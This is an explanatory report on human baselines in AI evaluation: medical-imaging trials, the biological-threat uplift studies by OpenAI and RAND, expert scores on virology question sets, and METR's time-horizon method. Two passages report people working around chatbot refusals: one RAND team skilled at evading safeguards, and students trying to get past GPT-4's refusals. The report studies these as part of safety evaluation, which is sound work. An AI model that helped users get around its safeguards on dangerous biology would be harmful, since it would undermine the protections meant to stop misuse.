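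### What a trial of assisted doctors measures

Unlike a side-by-side comparison, the Swedish trial did not score the program separately. The two approaches can favour different programs. Suppose a radiologist finds 80 of 100 cancers. Program A finds 85, including all 80 that the radiologist finds. Program B finds only 70, including 15 of the 20 that the radiologist misses. In a side-by-side comparison, A beats the radiologist and B loses. As an assistant, A could raise the total to at most 85, while B could raise it to 95.

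Whether B achieves this depends on the radiologist, who has to accept its correct suggestions and reject its false alarms. If the radiologist accepted only 5 of the 15 useful suggestions, the total would be 85. A radiologist who trusted the program too much might also stop looking carefully and miss cancers that the program overlooked. A trial includes all these effects because it measures the results doctors get when they use the program. It can also measure workload, which fell in the Swedish trial because some examinations needed only one reader.

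In another trial that Nagendran and colleagues described, with 1,058 patients, an AI system alerted doctors to possible growths during bowel examinations. Doctors who received the alerts found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 29% of patients, compared with 20% for doctors who didn't. This is direct evidence that the alerts helped, whether or not the system could have outperformed the doctors by itself. Uplift studies, including the randomised biology trials that researchers ran with novices in 2025 and 2026, also test whether AI helps people do a task better.

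The results of trials of this kind apply to the whole procedure, so Gommers and colleagues' main comparison cannot separate the benefit of the AI's help with detection from the effect of using it to assign readers. Such trials are also slow. The first women entered this one in April 2021 and the results on interval cancers appeared in January 2026, by which time developers could have replaced the program with a better one.

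## 2023 to 2024: the first uplift studies on biological threats

The Swedish mammography trial compared doctors who had AI with doctors who did not. In 2023, researchers began making the same kind of comparison for a harmful task, planning a biological attack. The human baseline in these uplift studies is the performance of the control group, who had only the internet.

A worrying result is hard to interpret without that baseline. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 classroom exercise in which chatbots gave non-scientists information that could be misused. The exercise had no control group, so it could not show how much the same people would have found with a search engine.

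In January 2024 OpenAI and RAND, an American research organisation, each published a study with a control group. Both studies tested models from 2023. Developers have since replaced those models with far more capable ones, so readers cannot use the findings to judge the models of 2026.

### One hundred people and five written tasks

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people from each cohort to a control group that used only the internet, and the other 25 to a group that used the internet and GPT-4. Control participants could be disqualified for using any AI tool, including the AI features of a search engine.

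The study divided the creation of a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific wrote one research task for each stage. Participants answered in writing and did no laboratory work. Each task concerned a different biological agent, so nobody could combine the answers into one plan. The supervised sessions lasted up to five hours. The median participant needed about three hours, and only two of the 100 ran out of time.

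Gryphon's specialists scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. An expert with a doctorate in virology applied a detailed rubric, a second expert confirmed the scores, and an AI model checked them again. The human graders were not told who had used GPT-4, but they may have been able to guess, because answers from people with the model tended to be longer.

Under the accuracy rubric, someone who missed an early step got no credit for later steps in the same part of the task. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objected that a person who made one early mistake could score much like a person who knew nothing. The rule is reasonable if the early mistake would make a real attempt fail. But it also makes scores more erratic, which makes a real difference between groups harder to detect.

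With GPT-4, mean accuracy was 0.88 points higher for the experts and 0.25 points higher for the students. Completeness was 0.82 points higher for the experts and 0.41 points higher for the students, although OpenAI noted that this might partly reflect how much people wrote down. GPT-4 made no clear difference to innovation, the time people took or how hard they found the tasks. OpenAI reported that none of the differences was statistically significant and concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

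Only the experts received a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. The experts and students therefore differed in the model they used as well as in their training, so these figures don't show that experts gain more from a chatbot than students do.

The gains also measure the effect of having access to GPT-4, which may be smaller than the effect of using it. Some people in the GPT-4 groups never used it. OpenAI kept them in the analysis because a real attacker might also ignore a useful tool.

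### The dispute over statistical significance

Researchers usually call a difference significant when its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than 5% of the time. This threshold works for a single test, but the more tests researchers run, the more likely they are to get a low p-value by luck. With 50 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

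The Bonferroni correction guards against this by making each test harder to pass:

corrected threshold = 0.05 / (number of tests)

OpenAI compared the groups on five measures for each of five tasks in two cohorts, for a total of 50 tests. If the correction for multiple comparisons covered all of them, a difference needed a p-value of 0.001 or lower to count as significant. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy, without a correction. The footnote most likely refers to the experts' 0.88-point difference.

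Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction was a mistake. He wrote that researchers need it when they search through many effects without a clear prior hypothesis, but this study had an obvious hypothesis, that access to GPT-4 makes people more accurate. He also pointed out that groups of 25 are small and that a non-significant result cannot prove there is no effect. He called for a larger study of experts with a single test chosen in advance.

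The correction made real effects much harder to detect. Suppose GPT-4 really raised scores by 0.8 standard deviations, which is a large effect (the standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread). With 25 people per group, a one-sided test at the usual threshold of 0.05 would detect that effect about 87% of the time. At a threshold of 0.001, it would do so about a third of the time.

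Some of Marcus's other evidence is weaker. He noted that on each of the five tasks, more experts scored at least 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it, and compared this to five coin tosses all landing tails, which has a probability of 1 in 32. But the same people did all five tasks, so a few unusually able people in the GPT-4 group could have put it ahead on every task. He also highlighted the formulation task, on which four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score, compared with one of the 25 without it. If GPT-4 had no effect, at least four of the five successes would still fall in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. He also picked this task out of five, and corrections for multiple comparisons are meant to guard against that kind of selection.

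He was right about the main result. Total accuracy was the natural measure to treat as primary, and a correction for 50 tests was much too strict for it. OpenAI listed five measures without naming a primary one, however, so choosing accuracy afterwards is convenient. The fairest reading is that the study found weak evidence of a real benefit to experts but was too small to measure that benefit well.

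OpenAI does not appear to have replied to Marcus directly, but it had already conceded part of his case in its report. It explained that conventional statistics are designed to limit false alarms, whereas in a safety test a missed danger may do much more harm. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) agree in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. They warn that a Bonferroni correction can hide real risks, and recommend publishing both corrected and uncorrected p-values. They also recommend making studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. When a result is not significant, they recommend an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect of that size. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a small pilot, recommends focusing more on how AI helps people and less on significance.

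No statistical test can determine whether an average gain of 0.88 points is dangerous. If all 25 experts improved by 0.88 points, perhaps none would come close to a workable answer. If three improved by more than seven points each and the rest not at all, the average would be about the same, but three people would have gone from poor answers to nearly complete ones. For this reason, OpenAI counted scores of 8 or more. It found more of them among participants with GPT-4 on almost every task, but the differences were again not statistically significant. OpenAI acknowledged that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous.

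### RAND's teams

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) studied complete plans instead of separate questions. Researchers from RAND and Gryphon Scientific played attackers in teams of three. The main comparison had 12 teams, three for each of four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two unidentified chatbots, labeled LLM A and LLM B. Mouton and colleagues suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew chatbots well. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

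Four specialists in biology and four in security judged the plans on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They scored the plans separately, discussed their reasons at a two-day meeting, and then gave final scores. Mouton and colleagues combined the biological and operational scores into one:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

A plan that scores 3 on both counts gets a viability of 3, while one that scores 5 and 1 gets only 2.2, because a real attack would need both parts to work.

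| Scenario | Internet only | With LLM A | With LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, 0.22 points below the internet-only teams. The p-value was 0.64, so the difference could easily be chance. None of the plans was good enough to be the basis for an effective attack.

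The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval for the chatbots' effect that runs from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. The study is reasonable evidence against a large average benefit from these two chatbots, but it does not rule out a modest one. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they could have detected a change of about one point. They concluded that planning an attack was beyond the abilities of the chatbots of summer 2023, but wrote that their results "could not disprove the existence of risk". Walsh thought that a study of written plans could not support RAND's public claim that such models do not increase the risk of an attack.

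Differences between teams affected the scores more than the chatbots did. Two extra teams with little knowledge of biology or chatbots scored 2.12 and 1.25, although both had a chatbot. A third extra team, skilled at getting around a chatbot's safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. Judging by its chat logs, the team seems to have owed its score to careful reading of scientific papers and hardly at all to the chatbot. The score is probably too high compared with the others, because only four judges assessed the plan and they skipped the discussion, which had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

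### What refusals did to the results

RAND's teams used chatbots with their safeguards in place. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and most of the teams using it said they had gone back to searching the internet. Their scores resembled those of the internet-only teams, as expected if they mostly used the same tool. LLM B refused less often, but it gave information in small pieces and users had to check the facts. One LLM B team said it had got the information it needed, but it received the lowest score of the 12 teams.

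A study in which the model sometimes refuses measures how much it helps people who have to work around its safeguards. That is the right measure for a company deciding whether a product is safe to offer as it stands. It can miss help the model could give without those safeguards, which matters if someone later finds a reliable way past them. OpenAI's study came closer to measuring this for the experts, who used a research version of GPT-4. The students used the standard version and spent a noticeable amount of time trying to get around its refusals. A simple text search found refusals or technical errors in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'.

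OpenAI named its use of the research version, its larger sample and its different tasks as possible reasons why its findings looked less reassuring than RAND's. The two studies differed in too many ways to show which of these was responsible. In its next experiment, OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to the internet, the ordinary GPT-4o or a research version that did not refuse, according to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). This design was better for finding the cause because comparing the two versions within one cohort separates the effect of refusals from the effect of expertise.

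Walsh noted that a company testing its own model has an apparent conflict of interest, but independent researchers may not be able to get a version without safeguards.

### The two designs compared with image recognition

| | OpenAI | RAND |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50 biologists with doctorates, 50 students | 12 teams of three researchers, plus three extra teams |
| Preparation | Training and practice with the model | A two-page introduction to the chatbot |
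| Time | Up to 5 hours, working alone | Up to 80 hours each over seven weeks |
| Tools in the AI groups | Internet and GPT-4, without refusals for experts | Internet and a chatbot with safeguards |
| Scoring | A rubric for each task | Specialists' judgement of the whole plan |
| Size of the main comparison | 25 people in each group | 4 plans without a chatbot, 8 with one |

These studies share several weaknesses with the image-recognition studies. Their samples were small, partly because specialists are expensive (OpenAI paid its experts $100 an hour, according to Walsh). OpenAI also limited the number of participants because everyone who took part would learn something about dangerous biology. These constraints are enough to explain the small samples, even if neither team copied earlier baselines.

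In an uplift study, participants who are new to chatbots may get too little out of them, which lowers only the AI group's score and makes the model look less helpful. On ImageNet, by contrast, people's unfamiliarity with the task lowered the human score and made the program look better. Very few of OpenAI's experts used chatbots every day, compared with about half the students. OpenAI found no link between chatbot experience and accuracy, but the subgroups were too small to rule one out.

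Specialists' opinions served as the ground truth, as they had for chest X-rays. No one could safely check whether a plan would work, so a mistake in the rubric or a blind spot shared by the judges would go undetected. Neither study tested practical skill, but later randomised trials did so with novices in a laboratory.

Unlike the image-recognition studies, the uplift studies had control groups and assigned people to groups at random. A1 had volunteered for the ImageNet test and trained himself, whereas the people who worked with GPT-4 were chosen at random. But random assignment cannot ensure that groups are comparable when there are only a handful of teams. In RAND's fourth scenario, the internet-only team spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of the exercise and received the lowest score of the four control teams. Both chatbots looked helpful in that scenario, possibly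 because the control team was weak.

The new design also left out the machine's own score, which every image-recognition comparison had included. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Without a score for the AI alone, neither study could show whether people had improved on the chatbot's answers, merely copied them, or done worse than the chatbot would have alone.

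## 2024 to 2026: expert scores on biology question sets

The uplift studies of January 2024 compared people with and without a chatbot but did not score the chatbot on its own. Sets of difficult biology questions provide that score. As on ImageNet, people and models answer the same questions and are graded against the same answer key, but the people are now scientists working in their own field. On the best-known of these tests, a model released in February 2024 scored higher than the median expert, and by mid-2026 leading models scored higher than every expert tested.

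### Questions from the laboratory

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, contains 322 questions about practical problems in virology. A typical question describes a laboratory situation and asks for the cause of a problem or the best next step. Images accompany 221 of the questions. The test covers methods that could be used for both medicine and misuse, but leaves out general biology methods and the most hazardous material.

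SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the biosecurity organisation collected the questions for its test. It recruited virologists by email and at a scientific conference. They needed at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was just under six years. Of these virologists, 68 wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then removed the questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web.

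That last step made the test harder for experts too, since they could also search the web. A low expert score on the remaining questions is therefore a poor measure of how well virologists handle routine work.

### Virologists in their own specialities

For the expert baseline, SecureBio gave each virologist a subset of questions that matched the areas they said they knew best. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the experts had not seen the questions before, had 15 to 30 minutes for each, and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. At that pace, one person would need between 80 and 161 hours to complete the whole test, so giving every expert all the questions would also have been impractical.

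The virologists averaged 22.1%. Like the traffic-sign baseline, this is an average across people, but each virologist answered a subset of questions matched to what they said they were good at. The matching favours the experts, because none of them lost marks on methods they had never used, while the models had to answer every question.

The ban on consulting colleagues puts the virologists at a disadvantage. SecureBio's account describes how doctoral students would show the results of a failed experiment to several people with two to twenty years of experience in the technique. A virologist working alone for half an hour is in a similar position to the radiologists who read chest X-rays without a patient history or a second opinion.

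Answers are marked correct if they match the consensus of a few virologists. SecureBio concluded that individual experts were worse than it had expected at identifying this consensus, and that leading models were surprisingly good at it. It attributes this to the models having learned from the whole field's writing, so that they reproduce something like a pooled answer. If so, the comparison resembles one person competing against a panel. An expert who correctly disagreed with the consensus would also be marked wrong, as in the X-ray studies that used radiologists' votes as the ground truth.

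### All-or-nothing marking

The VCT baseline used the same scoring rule as Reflection AI's biology tests. Each question lists four to ten statements, and misjudging any of them earns no marks. A question with six statements has 64 possible selections, so a random guess would be right less than 2% of the time. The experts' 22.1% is far above guessing, although it would be a poor score on an ordinary exam.

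Strict marking can also affect two equally knowledgeable performers differently. In this invented example, an expert and a model each answer five questions with six statements:

| Question | Statements the expert judged correctly | Statements the model judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Score with partial credit | 25 of 30 (83%) | 25 of 30 (83%) |
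| Score with all-or-nothing marking | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |

The expert and the model each made five mistakes. The expert's were spread over four questions and the model's over only two, so the model's strict score is three times as high.

Strict marking also magnifies real differences in knowledge. If every question had six statements and mistakes were independent, raising the share of statements judged correctly from 78% to 87% would raise the score from about 22% to about 43%. A model can therefore double the experts' score without knowing twice as much.

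The strict rule makes sense because one wrong decision can ruin an experiment, but it treats fatal and trivial mistakes alike. When Zhang and colleagues compared novices with and without AI, they supplemented the rule with edit distance, the number of statements someone would have to add or remove to reach the right answer. In the example above, the expert and the model both have an average edit distance of one statement per question. Calculating edit distance for the virologists' answers would show how much of the models' lead depends on the marking rule.

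### What "outperformed 94% of virologists" means

OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the full VCT. SecureBio also compared the model with each virologist on only the questions that virologist had answered, and o3 outscored 94% of the virologists. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored 81% of them, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet outscored 75%.

These percentages give a fairer comparison than 43.8% against 22.1%, because those two scores come from different selections of questions. The percentages also make the result more impressive, since the model beat most of the specialists on their own subjects.

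However, the percentage counts narrow and wide wins equally, and a score on a short subset depends a lot on luck. If a virologist who would get 22% of such questions right in the long run answered 20 of them, the score would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The percentage also describes only the virologists who took part, so it does not show that o3 knows more virology than 94% of the profession.

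Some experts answered very few of the questions on SecureBio's tests. In its April 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, SecureBio placed the model in the 100th percentile among experts on a test called World Class Biology. According to a note to the chart, the model beat every expert except one, who had answered only two questions.

### LAB-Bench and its multiple-choice questions

LAB-Bench, which Laurent and colleagues published in 2024, covers more of a biologist's work than VCT. Its tasks include finding facts in papers, reading figures and tables, searching databases, working with DNA sequences and correcting errors in laboratory protocols. The questions are multiple choice, with one correct answer each.

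*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes the multiple-choice format as a concession that made grading easier. The format also rewards guessing and helps people who can recognise a right answer but could not have produced it. Some of the DNA tasks are much easier with specialised software, so human scores on them depend partly on whether participants had that software and knew how to use it.

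Models have since passed the human score on LAB-Bench's questions about planning cloning experiments, which copy pieces of DNA. Laurent and colleagues noted this, but also pointed out that the human scores on those questions came with caveats in the original paper. Those scores are therefore a weak basis for calling a model superhuman.

LAB-Bench is also public, and a few participants in Zhang and colleagues' study came across its questions online while searching for information. A person or model with internet access might therefore find an answer instead of working it out.

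LABBench2 removed the answer options from most tasks and required people or models to find more of the material themselves. Model scores were 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on the original benchmark, so the models' earlier success had evidently depended partly on the format.

### Why open answers need a new baseline

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, OpenAI made a similar change to one part of LAB-Bench, converting 108 multiple-choice questions about protocols containing a serious error into short-answer questions. This made the test harder and more realistic, but the human score from the multiple-choice version no longer applied.

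Suppose an expert knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. The expert would score 55% on the old multiple-choice version (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25) and 40% on the new open-ended version. A model that scored 50% on the open-ended version would appear to be below expert level if compared with the multiple-choice baseline, even though it outscored the expert on the open-ended version. OpenAI avoided this mistake by testing its 19 scientists on the open-ended version.

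Open-ended questions also need a rule about how many guesses to allow. LABBench2 instructs models to name a single error because they tend to suggest several. Without that instruction, a model could earn credit by listing many possible errors, much as ImageNet's top-5 scoring gave credit if any of five guesses was correct.

The same OpenAI report used several kinds of human score:

| Test | Format | Human score |
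|---|---|---|
| Open version of the LAB-Bench protocol questions | Short answer | Median 42%, consensus 54% |
| Questions on unwritten laboratory knowledge, made with Gryphon Scientific | Multiple choice | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench, based on unpublished protocols | Short answer | 80th percentile 36.4% |
| An earlier set of 350 virology questions from SecureBio | Multiple choice | Average 40% |

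On the Gryphon questions, every model tested scored above 63% and none scored above 80%, so whether they had passed the experts depended on which of those two figures was used as the baseline. The 36.4% comes from 12 people, so it depends mainly on the third- and fourth-best scores. SecureBio's earlier set and VCT both test how well people solve problems in virology experiments, but the average was 40% on the earlier set and 22.1% on VCT, so a model's score on one set cannot be compared with the human score on the other.

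### Scores in 2026

The expert baseline for VCT has hardly changed since 2025, while model scores have kept rising. GPT-5.5 reached 52.0% in April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4% that month, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the evaluations in Anthropic's report on the model. Small gaps between these scores may reflect differences in prompting, because different organisations ran the tests.

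SecureBio uses VCT with three other tests. The table compares GPT-5.5 with the experts on all four.

| Test | Subject | Experts' average | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology | 22.1% | 52.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory methods | 32.5% | 56.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work with pathogens of high concern | 31.0% | 64.7% |
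| World Class Biology | Knowledge that few specialists have | Under 15% | 53.2% |

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored higher than any human expert on all four tests, according to SecureBio's mid-2026 *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. It improved most on World Class Biology, where it reached 68%.

The newest results come from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, published in December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on VCT, roughly three points higher than GPT-6 Astra. It scored about the same on VCT-v2, an updated version that is harder to answer by shortcuts. This suggests that accidental clues in the original questions explain little of its success. The model improved slightly on the pathogen test but did worse than earlier models on the other two tests.

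These scores are corrected to leave out questions the model refused to answer. If a model refuses 90 of 100 questions and gets eight of the other ten right, its corrected score is 80%, although it answered only 8% of the test correctly. The correction matters most for models with strong safeguards. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on the pathogen test, yet its corrected score was higher than GPT-5.5's. A corrected score is a fair estimate of what a model could do without its refusals only if the refused questions are about as hard as the ones it answered. GPT-5.5 refused almost none of the pathogen questions, so its score does not have this problem.

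### Saturation of the expert baseline

The top score on VCT is about 61%, so the test is not saturated and can still show which of two models is better. But the expert baseline no longer separates the leading models, because they all beat it.

Models have less room to improve on other biology tests. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, SecureBio researcher Cai (2025) called many of these tests "pretty much saturated". In the RAND report *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) also found that many tasks were no longer informative, but that a group of harder tasks still separated models. Recent gains were concentrated in those harder tasks.

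If a harmful project would require someone to solve difficult laboratory problems, a model that does far worse than experts on such problems probably cannot supply that expertise, provided testers have tried hard to get its best performance. Its developer then has some grounds for ruling out the danger. Companies built this reasoning into the thresholds they use when deciding whether to release a model.

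A score above the experts' removes the reassurance that a lower score would give, but it does not show that the model is dangerous. A harmful project would also require materials, equipment, practical ability and many decisions that no question covers. SecureBio itself says that VCT does not measure how hazardous a model is, and that researchers use all the techniques in it for beneficial work every day.

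Harder questions can restore the comparison only for a while. In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, an essay on leaving his post as head of SecureBio's AI group, Seth Donoughe explained that experts have to write the questions and check the answers, so nobody can supply a reliable answer key once models know more than the experts. Early signs of this appeared on VCT, where SecureBio found a few cases in which AI models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers. Reviewers of ImageNet faced the same difficulty when the predictions of leading networks began to match the new labels better than the original labels did.

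Donoughe proposes setting tasks that people cannot do but can check, such as predicting the result of a new experiment. OpenAI has begun to try this. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test in which the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. Seven academics supplied the 21 unpublished results used as ground truth. Experimental results provide evidence that does not depend on experts' opinions, but 21 is a very small sample. If a model predicted 70% of them correctly, the standard error would be 10 percentage points. Donoughe accepts that the approach cannot be used to judge a new theory or research direction, whose value may take years to become clear.

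### Question scores and laboratory skill

The main reason to think VCT measures something real is the source of its questions. Virologists wrote them about problems they had met in the laboratory, and SecureBio removed those that a web search could answer, so a high score is hard to explain as recall of textbook facts. SecureBio asked some participants whether an AI that matched their performance would help them, and almost all expected large productivity gains. However, none of them was using a language model at work, so they were not speaking from experience.

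Sceptics argue that much of a biologist's skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and cannot easily write it down. Donoughe, who spent 16 years as a research biologist, thinks they exaggerate. He wrote that when his group looked closely, scientists tended to overestimate their own abilities, how much they agreed with each other, and how hard it was to put their knowledge into words. He gave no figures. In the same post, his colleague Ben Mueller cited a laboratory check in which a robot assembled a piece of DNA by following instructions written by an AI. This shows that a model's written advice can work in practice, but the robot did the handling that a beginner might get wrong.

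The human scores may also be too low. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* cautioned that its experts' scores on a related set of computer-based tasks varied widely, and that it is hard to reproduce the conditions under which a motivated person works. A scientist whose own project depended on the answer might spend days on a problem that a test participant gives up on after half an hour.

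A more basic objection is that VCT's questions leave out part of troubleshooting. In every question, a virologist has already noticed that something is wrong, chosen the relevant details and described them clearly. A person at the bench has to do all of that before asking for help. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* nevertheless described the result as models outperforming most virologists at troubleshooting practical laboratory work. Cai acknowledged that VCT is limited to single questions and answers. SecureBio replies that manuals, tutorials and AI models can help a non-expert get far enough to ask a good question.

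In Zhang and colleagues' study, people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments averaged 27.7% on VCT with access to AI, more than the experts' 22.2%. Access to a chatbot had not taught them to handle cells or keep samples free of contamination. Their scores are good evidence that non-experts could now get expert-level written advice, but only a laboratory trial could show whether they could apply it.

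## 2024 to 2026: human working time as the measure of software and AI research tasks

On the biology question sets, people and models answered the same questions and evaluators compared their scores. For software and AI research, evaluators now often time skilled people on each task and use that time as the measure of its difficulty. They then work out the task length at which a model fails half the time, so the model's result is a length of time, such as two hours, instead of a percentage.

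Human working time is a suitable measure for evaluators who want to know whether a model could carry out a long piece of AI research or a cyberattack without human help. The share of short questions a model answers correctly is weak evidence about that. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gave a further reason to use working time, which is that models saturate individual benchmarks more and more quickly and scores on different benchmarks cannot be compared. Working time puts a three-second task and an eight-hour task on the same scale.

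### RE-Bench and HCAST

Kwa and colleagues work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and they took most of their human data from two METR projects. The first, RE-Bench (2024), has seven open-ended machine-learning engineering problems, such as making a training program run faster without changing what it does. Participants had eight hours to score as high as they could on each problem. Wijk and colleagues created RE-Bench and collected 71 attempts by 61 experts. About 82% of the attempts scored above zero, and 24% matched or beat a strong solution that METR had prepared.

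Whether the experts beat the models depended on the time allowed. With two hours per problem, the best AI agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. Nobody worked on a problem for 32 hours, so Wijk and colleagues used the best result from several separate attempts for that budget. Reporting only one of these time budgets could have made the same models look much better or much worse than experts.

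HCAST (2025) sets a target score and measures how long people take to reach it, whereas RE-Bench fixes the time and measures the score. Its 189 tasks cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and take people from about a minute to many hours. People made 563 attempts at the HCAST tasks and worked on them for more than 1,500 hours in total.

METR used the same pool of participants for HCAST and RE-Bench. They were professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. On HCAST they worked in the same computer environment as the models and could not use AI tools. RE-Bench allowed AI tools, which may have raised the human scores.

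On HCAST, METR paid people bonuses for completing tasks and for finishing faster than others. This also gave people who were stuck a reason to guess or give up, since they could expect to earn more on another task. Kwa and colleagues used 97 HCAST tasks and kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460. Most of the others had failed, and METR excluded some for reasons such as forbidden use of AI. On the longer tasks, people often failed more than half the time.

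### From working times to a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues combined these tasks with 66 very short ones, such as choosing which of four files probably contains a password. They rated each task by the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully, which limits the influence of one very slow person. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) The exceptions were the RE-Bench problems, which they all rated at eight hours. They counted a model as successful on one of these if it reached the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

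They then fitted a curve for each model:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero, so the chance of success is σ(0), or 50%. The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that best match the model's successes and failures.

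In this invented example, a model attempts each of four tasks eight times:

| Human time | Successes out of 8 | Chance of success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 7 | 87% |
| 1 hour | 5 | 65% |
| 4 hours | 3 | 35% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 13% |

The curve crosses 50% at two hours, which is the model's time horizon, even though no task in the example takes two hours. It crosses 80% at about 26 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap for real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

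A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page of estimates, gives results for OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

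In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

### Failed attempts

The curve depends only on the ratio of h to t, so doubling every human time would double every model's horizon but leave the doubling time the same. Errors in the human data can therefore make a horizon badly wrong without changing the trend, provided they affect short and long tasks by the same factor.

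Dropping failed human attempts makes tasks look shorter. Suppose one person finishes a task in four hours and two others give up after eight. Only the successful attempt counts, so the task is rated at four hours. Failures were most common on long tasks, so the ratings for those tasks are probably the furthest off. If the two longest tasks in the example should have been rated at 8 and 32 hours, the model's horizon would rise from 2 hours to about 2.8.

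Kwa and colleagues acknowledged this bias but accepted it for two reasons. They had too few attempts to estimate how people's chance of success grows with time, and many people seemed to fail because they were bored, interrupted or keen to move on to a better-paying task. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that accounting for the failures raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47%.

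Kwa and colleagues used the same method to calculate a 50% horizon for the people who supplied the times. It was only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. The researchers consider this figure artificially low because participants had an incentive to give up. Even so, a model with a two-hour horizon may succeed on these tasks more often than the people METR timed.

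### Estimated times

METR relies on estimates for tasks without a measured human time, which included 21 tasks in the 2025 paper. The larger set that METR (2026) released in January 2026 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. The estimates therefore matter most at the lengths where the newest models begin to fail.

Kwa and colleagues had some evidence of how wrong time estimates can be. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, includes estimates of how long each repair would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's participants tried four repairs estimated at under 15 minutes and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two repairs estimated at one to four hours took them two to three hours.

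Errors of this kind affect the trend. If time estimates are too low only for the short tasks, weak models' horizons come out too short, and later models appear to have improved faster than they did. Horizons calculated from SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from 2024 on METR's own tasks. Six tasks are too few to determine how much of the difference came from the estimates, but the error is in the direction that would shorten the doubling time.

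The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. METR's January 2026 revision raised the estimate of GPT-5's time horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

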